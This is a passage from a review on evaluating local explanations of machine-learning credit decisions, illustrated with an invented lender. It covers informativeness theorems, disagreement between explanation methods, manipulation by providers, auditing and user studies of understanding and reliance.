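Sokol and Vogt present no experiment showing that their approach finds more faults than testing the whole system. They offer a way to reason about evaluation, but no fixed procedure or pass marks. They also suggest that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as a counterfactual, needs only technical validation because researchers have already tested that type on people. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that findings from user studies often do not transfer to other settings. Even if earlier studies show that people can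 understand counterfactuals in general, the lender's customers may not understand this letter.

The lender also could not test every part with existing methods. Sokol and Vogt regard explaining as a conversation in which people ask questions and correct misunderstandings, and they find that methods for evaluating such exchanges are largely missing. If a refused applicant phones to ask whether a higher income would have been enough, the answer depends on a staff member who may have only the letter to work from.

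## Informativeness: does the explanation narrow down what the model will do?

The applicant who phones about a higher income is asking about an application that the letter does not describe. The staff member can answer only if the letter reveals something about how the model treats other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) express this requirement mathematically. They call an explanation informative if it rules out model behaviour that the prediction alone does not.

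### What an explanation rules out

The definition starts from every model that the recipient considers possible, given what they know about the system. For example, the recipient may know only that the model is a decision tree. Some of these models give the applicant the score that the lender reported, and they form the set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. Those that also fit the explanation form the smaller set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other inputs, and write $\mathcal F|_S$ for all the combinations of outputs that the models in a set could produce on it. The explanation is informative if

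$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation leaves fewer combinations possible.

Suppose the refused applicant knows that the lender's score depends only on the two yes-or-no features, low income and missed payment. The applicant's own score is 0.30. The model could approve or refuse each of the other three kinds of applicant, so there are eight possible patterns of decisions.

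A letter that only repeats the score leaves all eight patterns possible. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation trivial because it rules out no model, even though it is perfectly faithful. The counterfactual explanation, that the applicant would have been approved with a clean payment record, leaves four patterns. The SHAP attributions of −0.15 and −0.25 leave three, but only if the applicant also knows how common each feature is and works backwards through the formula.

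Both explanations are informative, but the one that excludes more patterns is less useful. The following invented model gives the refused applicant the same score as the lender's model, and the same attributions to two decimal places.

| Invented scores | Missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Higher income | 0.35 | 0.99 |

Under this model, neither a clean record nor a higher income alone would have been enough. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attributions whether one change would be enough, but can learn this from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also define it without regard to whether anyone could extract the information, and few applicants would work through the algebra.

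An explanation can also be non-trivial, meaning that it excludes at least one model, and still be uninformative. A gradient explanation reports the output's slope for each feature at the applicant's own values. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so the slope is almost always zero. A reported slope of zero excludes only trees with a split exactly at one of the applicant's values, such as their income. Moving that split slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and treats any given sample of other applicants as before.

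Whether an explanation is informative can depend on what the recipient already knows. If the recipient knows the model is a straight line, its score and slope at one point determine it completely. If the line may have wiggles, however small, the slope at one point is uninformative. Reporting the slope also adds nothing if the recipient already knew it.

### Which explanations are informative for which models

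Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule that covers the applicant, such as "low income and a missed payment". It comes with its precision, the share of covered cases that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope has a limit and can change only gradually |
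| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The model is a decision tree, whatever its depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
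| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any of these trees or functions |

An exact nearest counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest, so the last row matters less than it seems to.

The negative results share a method of proof. It starts with any model that fits the prediction and changes it in a region too small to contain any of the sampled inputs. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the changed model can have the reported explanation and still give the same output on every sampled input. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any sampled outputs that were consistent with the prediction.

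The proof is less obvious for SHAP, because its attributions depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant, even those that otherwise differ greatly. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A tree of unlimited depth can give each sampled input its own tiny region with any output, then adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average. The result holds even for models that add up one tree per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, because knowing what an income of £18,000 contributes does not reveal what £19,000 would contribute.

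Many real applicants share values, such as the same whole-pound income or the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so the theorem does not cover the two-feature table, where SHAP was informative. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid, provided the data fill the grid. In one of their examples, the two features are always equal, and SHAP is uninformative because it uses combinations of values that never occur.

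A depth limit helps because a tree with *K* levels of splits has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> different outputs. With three levels there are at most eight, so knowing a few of them soon limits what the others can be. But if the lender's model adds up 500 trees of six levels each, the equivalent single tree could have 3,000 levels, and the proof would require a sample of about 2<sup>3000</sup> applicants. SHAP would count as informative under the theorem, but the guarantee would be worthless in practice.

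### A worked example with one feature

Suppose another invented lender uses a smooth model, and only income varies. An applicant who earns £18,000 scores 0.30, and the cut-off is again 0.50. The lender reports a slope of 0.10 for each £10,000 of income. It also guarantees that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is at most 0.20 in size.

Let *t* be a rise in income, in units of £10,000. The slope after a rise of *t* can be at most 0.10 + 0.20*t*. Adding up these slopes gives the highest possible score:

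$$f(t)\le 0.30+0.10\,t+0.10\,t^2$$

This is below 0.50 exactly when *t*² + *t* < 2, which for a rise in income means *t* < 1. The applicant therefore knows that any rise smaller than £10,000 would leave the refusal in place. The guarantee weakens quickly as the rise gets larger, and for a rise of £20,000 the score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90.

Without the bound on the second derivative, the slope at the applicant's income does not limit the model's output at any other income. A smooth model could output 0.30 with a slope of 0.10 at £18,000 and still output 0.90 at £18,100.

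A limit on the slope alone does not make the explanation informative. If the slope never exceeds 0.40 in size, the applicant can work out without the reported slope that the score stays below 0.50 for any rise under £5,000. Adding the reported slope would not extend this range, because the slope might jump to nearly 0.40 just above £18,000. With both limits in place, the explanation is informative because the reported slope extends the range from £5,000 to £10,000.

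The bound on the second derivative only has to hold within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues show that, over continuously differentiable functions with a limited slope, a gradient explanation is informative if the provider guarantees a limit on how fast the explanation can change within that distance. In the example, a guarantee for incomes up to £28,000 would be enough.

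### When explanation methods disagree

A lender first has to decide which explanation to report. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they named different top features, ranked features differently or gave a feature opposite signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, which the methods calculate on different scales.

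Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several models. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven, and more still on news articles. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the patches similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90.

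The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the original lender's refused applicant, the slope for income is zero because a slightly higher income would not change the score. SHAP gives income −0.15 because it compares the applicant with everyone else. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such differences in what the methods calculate, and call the question of which is correct "usually ill-posed". A lender can still ask which explanation answers the applicant's question.

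*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Home ownership ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. These rankings describe the whole model, but a similar difference for one applicant could change the main reason given in a refusal letter.

Other choices matter less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping a numerical feature such as age into bands barely changed SHAP and LIME rankings. The median rank correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.979. Running LIME twice with different random numbers changed its rankings more, with a correlation of 0.944. An assessor should therefore first measure which choices affect the explanations in question.

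### When the provider has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that disagreement between explanations is a much greater problem when the people involved have opposing interests. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer the one that is hardest to challenge.

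The argument begins with the claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for an output. Plausible methods therefore give different explanations, and nobody can show that any one of them is the correct one. The provider chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, so it can pick a convenient explanation without stating anything false. An outsider will struggle to prove the choice was improper.

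Bordt and colleagues support this with several small experiments. On the German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. A bank could therefore change its explanations by switching to an equally accurate model.

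A provider can also manipulate explanations. SHAP tests a model partly on combinations of features that few real applicants have, so a dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on those unusual inputs. The discrimination would then not show up in the explanations.

The argument is strongest when the provider makes all the choices in private and after seeing the results. If the lender fixes the method, settings and reference data beforehand, for a reason connected to what applicants need, it has less room to pick a convenient explanation, though it could still choose a convenient model. Even without a unique true reason, some statements about a model are better than others, because rerunning the model can show that a counterfactual is true or that the letter about low savings is false.

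The invented lender could still mislead the applicant with a true statement. If it feared a complaint that it used income unfairly, it could send only the counterfactual about the missed payment. An assessor would have to ask which other counterfactuals the software found and why the lender left them out.

### Auditing explanations from outside

An outsider might try to catch a dishonest provider by collecting many decisions and explanations and checking whether they fit together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data this would take. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule or formula $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$. Its error is the share of cases in the region for which the two give different decisions:

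$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor can estimate this error only from cases that fall inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases that the smallest region covers.

The original lender's rule about low income and missed payments would supply 5,000 relevant cases a year. With 60,000 applications a year, an explanation that covered only one applicant in a million would supply about one case every 17 years.

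Regions can be far smaller than this when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a geometric example in which any linear explanation of certain points either gives the wrong decision for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. They conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot audit explanations of complex models, and that an auditor needs access to the model.

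Their analysis does not cover SHAP, which has no obvious region of this kind. They accept that anchors for tables with few features can be both useful and auditable. A lender that wants outsiders to be able to check its letters therefore has a reason to prefer broad rules.

If an examiner can submit test cases to the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the provider's explanations and testing the model directly for problems such as discrimination. This is good advice for auditing the model, but somebody still has to check the letters, because applicants will rely on them and can't run such tests.

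Cryptography can prevent some kinds of cheating. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first commits to one model, so that it cannot later change the model unnoticed. The bank then sends each customer a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from that model, without revealing the model. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds.

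Such a proof would stop a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but the bank could still commit to a convenient model at the start, and a correctly computed LIME explanation can still be uninformative. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) adds that cryptographic audits typically depend on the provider's cooperation. It also describes an alternative in which auditors use their own knowledge of the correct answers to detect manipulation, which works as long as the provider does not know exactly what they know.

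### How far these arguments reach

The theorems about informativeness concern explanations of single decisions on tabular data. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. Neither their results nor the main argument of Bordt and colleagues covers models that people can read directly or explanations of a whole model. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this.

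Within that scope, the negative results hold even when the provider is honest and the explanations are computed perfectly. They also hold for any finite number of explanations together, although for anchors this covers only rules that do not overlap. The definition is easy to meet, since an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny area around the applicant. Meeting it is therefore only a modest achievement, and an explanation that fails has a serious weakness.

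The definition's main limitation is that it covers only certainties, not high probabilities. Suppose the lender checks its rule on 3,000 random applicants covered by the rule and finds no exceptions. The lender can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand covered applicants is an exception. Under the theorem, the rule is still uninformative over trees of any depth unless its precision is exactly 100%, because the exceptions might include whichever applicants somebody samples next. But a refused applicant would find it useful to know that hardly anyone in the same position gets approved. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a version of their framework based on high probability remains to be developed.

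The classes of models are also worst cases, since a tree of any depth can behave erratically in ways that training on real loan data may never produce. An explanation might therefore make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules nothing out. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. They object to relying on them where a wrong conclusion would do serious harm, and a refusal letter that leads an applicant to try the wrong remedy is such a case.

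The Tübingen researchers who proved the theorems also wrote much of the work on auditing and opposing interests. This does not weaken the proofs, but their shared view of what the proofs mean for practice should not be counted as independent opinions.

### What to report with an explanation

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose giving the recipient additional facts about the model, such as a limit on its complexity. Von Luxburg, one of the researchers, is due to speak on the subject in December at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026), and in her abstract she suggests adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations. Most applicants couldn't use a bound on a second derivative, but they could use the conclusion that follows from it. The table gives examples. The first two rows concern the lender with the smooth model, and the others the original lender.

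| Explanation (all figures invented) | Fact to report with it | What the applicant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is 0.10 per £10,000 | The second derivative is at most 0.20 in size up to £28,000 | A rise of less than £10,000 would not be enough |
| An income of £40,000 would have scored 0.58 | The slope is at most 0.40 per £10,000 | Any income from £38,000 to £42,000 would have led to approval |
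| The model refuses people with a low income and a missed payment | The rule has no exceptions and covers one applicant in twelve | Changing anything else would not help |
| Low income contributed −0.15 and the missed payment −0.25 | The score would be 0.60 without the low income and 0.70 without the missed payment | Either change would have been enough |

For an auditor, the lender should also record the model's type and size, the explanation method, and the method's settings and reference data, along with when and why it chose them. It should report how often other reasonable methods would have named different main reasons. If it selected one counterfactual from many, it should explain how.

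The assessor should distinguish guaranteed bounds from estimates. The stability tests described earlier try only some of the possible alterations to an input, so they may miss the largest change and can only estimate it. For a small set of decision trees, the lender can get a bound by checking every branch. For a large neural network, a useful bound may be impossible to calculate, and the lender might have to train a simpler or smoother model to get one. If the lender has no bound, the assessor should record that the explanation describes one decision and provides no guarantee about others.

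More precise information also helps people who want to cheat. An applicant who learns that every income from £38,000 to £42,000 leads to approval knows what income to put on a false application. The lender would have to repeat its test with doctored applications after adding these facts to the letter.

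## Understanding and usefulness: tests with people

A mathematical analysis can show what an applicant could work out from a letter, but only by testing the letter on people can the lender learn what they actually take from it. If most readers come away thinking that only the missed payment mattered, the letter hasn't explained the decision to them, however faithful and informative it is. The result of a test depends on what the test measures.

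Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation. Felt understanding is how well they think they understand the model or its decision. Demonstrated understanding is the understanding they can show, for example by predicting the model's outputs for other cases. A test can also measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation. The table gives a way to measure each of these and a case where the result would mislead the lender.

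| What the test measures | A measurement for the invented lender | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Applicants rate the letter from 1 to 7 | A courteous letter that explains nothing gets a 6 |
| Felt understanding | Applicants rate the statement "I understand the lender's decision" | An applicant who read the false letter about low savings agrees strongly |
| Demonstrated understanding | Applicants predict the model's decision on 20 other applications | An applicant predicts approval every time and is usually right |
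| Better decisions | Loan officers judge past applications with known outcomes | Officers do better only because they copy the model more often |

Scores on forward simulation, a common test of demonstrated understanding, depend on which applications the lender chooses. The invented model refuses only one applicant in twelve, so somebody who ignored the letter and always predicted approval would be right about 92% of the time. With ten refusals and ten approvals, the same strategy would be right 50% of the time. But an applicant who wrongly believes that the model refuses everyone with a missed payment would still get about 18 of the 20 right, because few approved applicants have missed one. To expose that mistake, the lender has to add higher earners with missed payments.

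Many studies measure trust, which is an attitude, instead of reliance, which is what people do. A loan officer may distrust the model and still follow it to save time. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, while the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that asked participants about their reliance on an AI system and also recorded how often they used its predictions. The record of behaviour is more useful to a lender, but more frequent use is not always better, because over-reliance includes accepting the system's incorrect outputs. The lender also needs to know whether its officers followed the model in the right cases.

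### Ratings and explanations without information

Ratings are quick to collect. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a study of lending, three loan professionals with at least 14 years' experience rated messages for staff on criteria including how well each message conveyed the reason for a decision. Prospective applicants rated messages for customers on qualities such as clarity, fairness and trust. Such ratings can identify a confusing message but cannot show whether an applicant would choose a remedy that works.

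People's ratings of different qualities, such as their understanding and trust, tend to rise together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants reported better understanding and more trust when they saw added explanations, and those who reported larger gains in understanding also reported larger gains in trust. Both measures were self-reported, so neither shows that participants understood the system or that it deserved their trust.

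A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but carries no real information. For example, "Your score was below the cut-off" is placebic for an applicant who already knows they were refused. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested such explanations in chess lessons. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked for people who knew the rules of chess.

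The participants first worked through up to ten practice chess puzzles, each with a two-move solution that used one of two standard tactics. After a wrong move, a computer assistant recommended the best move. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group instead received an actionable explanation with the recommendation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements about the practice, the assistant and its explanations.

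A puzzle score was 1/√(moves × seconds). Someone who found both moves without a mistake would score 0.129 in 30 seconds and 0.102 in 48 seconds.

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score | People in the test analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 20 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 25 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 25 |

The actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group (p = 0.024). But the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50) or the assistant (p = 0.85), or in how much they thought the assistant had explained (p = 0.21). A researcher who collected only ratings would have missed the difference in what people learned.

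Two of the researchers' other predictions failed. People were no more satisfied with placebic explanations than with no explanations, and the actionable group did not significantly outperform the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. With about 30 survey responses per group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, so the results do not prove that people liked all three versions equally.

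The lender can still use this method when it tests whether applicants can name a change that would lead to approval. It could give the comparison group the letter about the cut-off. If applicants who get the real letter do no better, they are not taking in its information, even if they like it more.

### How correct an explanation must be for people to understand

Developers usually assume that people will understand a model better if its explanations are more faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how correct the explanations were and measuring how well people could predict the model's decisions.

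The researchers generated artificial curves of 200 points, which an AI system supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained one decisive stretch of 30 points, with a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The rest varied at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the decisive stretch by eye. The researchers assigned the classes themselves, without a real model, based on each curve's decisive peak or valley, and presented them as the AI's decisions.

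A heatmap, drawn to resemble a feature attribution, highlighted part of each curve. For one group of participants, it covered exactly the decisive stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Even a fully correct heatmap only showed people where to look, so they still had to learn that a peak there meant class A.

The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to the groups. Each participant predicted the AI's decision on 20 training curves and saw the right answer after each one. They then predicted another 20 without seeing the answers. Each class made up half of the curves, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

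| Correctness of the explanations | Participants | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

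Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. Individual results give this some support. With fully correct explanations, participants fell into two clusters, one near chance and one well above it, and 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

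The flat stretch below 70% is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. Participants at 70% were already within 4.4 points of guessing, so their accuracy could barely fall further. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same four averages. Testing more levels between 70% and 100%, as Baer and colleagues propose, would help distinguish a threshold from a steady decline.

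After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 named the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. The nine may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put an abstract shape into words. Conversely, at 85% correctness, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule got fewer than 16 curves right. Across all groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it.

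A lender should test both whether people can predict the model's decisions and whether they understand the reasons for them. A loan officer who can predict the decisions but misunderstands the reasons may give a customer bad advice. An applicant who can recite the reasons may still not know whether a higher income would be enough for approval.

Participants' opinions of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although average accuracy was close to guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly not at all when they were less correct. A lender that relied on such ratings would be most likely to be misled when its explanations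 were faulty.

These percentages do not apply to other measures of faithfulness. The invented letter's faithfulness score of 0.80 came from computed tests against a model, and does not mean that 80% of the letter points to the right features. The experiment is also limited because its simulated AI followed a simple rule and never made a mistake. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a heatmap that is 70% correct is worse than none. Its firmest result is that more than half of the people given fully correct explanations still did not learn to predict the AI well.

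Earlier researchers had compared existing explanation methods to see whether computed metrics were linked to human results. As Baer and colleagues recount, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between metric scores and how well people and an AI system classified images together. Colin and colleagues used forward simulation with images and also found no clear link. On some of their datasets, people did worse with the explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues compared three methods using metrics, tasks and people's ratings, and found that the best method depended on the kind of evaluation.

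Those studies could not isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods also differed in how their explanations looked and how complicated they were. People could also often recognise the pictures without any explanation. Other researchers had deliberately shown people wrong explanations of bird species, architectural styles and logic puzzles, and found that these harmed performance. But they compared only correct explanations with wrong ones, and measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model. The new experiment avoids these problems but is less realistic. It is the best evidence so far that large losses of correctness matter to people, but it does not show whether the small differences between competing methods do.

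### A sound test of decisions

Explanations should lead loan officers to follow the model only when it is right, which is called appropriate reliance. A single accuracy figure can hide a failure to achieve this. Suppose two similar groups of officers review the same 100 past applications, and the model is right about 80 and wrong about 20. One group sees only the model's output, and the other also sees an explanation.

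| Invented results | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the model when it is right | 70% (56 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) |
| Officers overrule the model when it is wrong | 50% (10 of 20) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Correct decisions overall | 66% | 78% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but the officers catch only 2 of the model's errors instead of 10. The only change is that they agree with the model more often. Even with the explanation, they are less accurate than the model alone, which would be right 80% of the time.

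The result also depends on how often the model is wrong in the test. If it were wrong on half the applications and the officers behaved the same way, their accuracy would fall from 60% to 52.5%, and the explanation would seem harmful. The lender should therefore use the error rate it expects in practice. If that is 5%, an officer who reviews 40 applications will see only two errors, so collecting 120 decisions on wrong outputs would take 60 officers. Planting more errors would reduce the number of officers needed, but officers who keep finding mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

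The comparison group should see the model's output without an explanation. If that group did not see the output either, the lender could not tell whether the explanation or the output caused any difference between the groups. Each officer should be in only one group, because someone who has seen explanations may apply what they learned to later files.

The participants should be the intended users, doing something close to the real task, though researchers often have to compromise on this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how laypeople misinterpret explanations of credit decisions, used data on credit lines secured against people's homes but presented the case as a request for a higher credit card limit, which its participants found more familiar. That is reasonable for studying misreadings in general, but a lender testing a mortgage letter needs participants who might apply for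 a mortgage.

Researchers have observed the pattern shown in the invented table in real studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, even incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall performance, but the review also lists this study among three in which reliance was associated with over-reliance or a related bias.

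More convincing explanations do not necessarily help people outperform an AI system. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports how often participants followed a system when it was right and when it was wrong, and how many were more accurate than the system. Of the 80 people who saw only the system's predictions, 24 were more accurate than it. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations designed to persuade.

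A lender can also check beforehand whether an explanation would add useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's value in practice as people's average accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The paper re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people were not already using. The paper suggests running a pilot without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information people lack. If the lender's officers already notice every missed payment, for example, an explanation that points one out will not improve their decisions.

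### Whether explanations improve decisions

In experiments so far, explanations have added little to the benefit of the AI's predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who had both predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. They outperformed people who had predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 54th percentile of that group.

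Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain over predictions alone was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Large successes and failures seem to be rare. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average gain stayed at 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

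Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, explanations by example 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Even if they are real, they aren't a reason for a lender to drop its counterfactual letter, because the studies concern people who make decisions with an AI system's help. A refused applicant wants to know what to do about a decision the lender has already made.

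Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that most experiments give people no chance to learn in which cases the AI is reliable. They re-analysed 74 studies, only 10 of which gave participants feedback on the correct answers in any condition. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but this estimate rests on only 24 results and its range of plausible values includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain this gap.

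The suggestion is worth testing in lending, where a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The lender could train some loan officers on old loans with known outcomes, then check whether they use the explanations better than officers without this training.

The largest recent analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, which is more encouraging than Haag's result. However, this comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in their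 tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in future experiments. They also left out simple predictive models, so the finding may not apply to the lender's decision trees.

### Trials with professionals

Many of the trials with professionals come from medicine. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI system's prediction. When they also saw a heatmap of the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. This fits Haag's finding that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

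Other medical trials have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Their effect on clinicians' trust also varied. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which could help them reject such advice.

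Professionals can also be tested on cases with no known right answer, using expert judgment as the standard. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses using the records of 40 patients. They worked without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. The researchers compared their choices with an expert panel's doses. A lender could ask senior underwriters to judge applications it had refused, then compare those judgments with decisions its officers make with and without explanations. This would show whether explanations bring officers closer to expert opinion, though the experts may share the officers' mistakes.

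Small studies with experts are better suited to improving a design. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to evaluate a tool that displays rules and several kinds of feature attribution side by side. The specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the attributions, so the developers know what to fix. But the opinions of three people do not show that users would trust the model less when it is wrong.

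### Language models as substitute judges

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried using language models as judges. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method. They told it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness.

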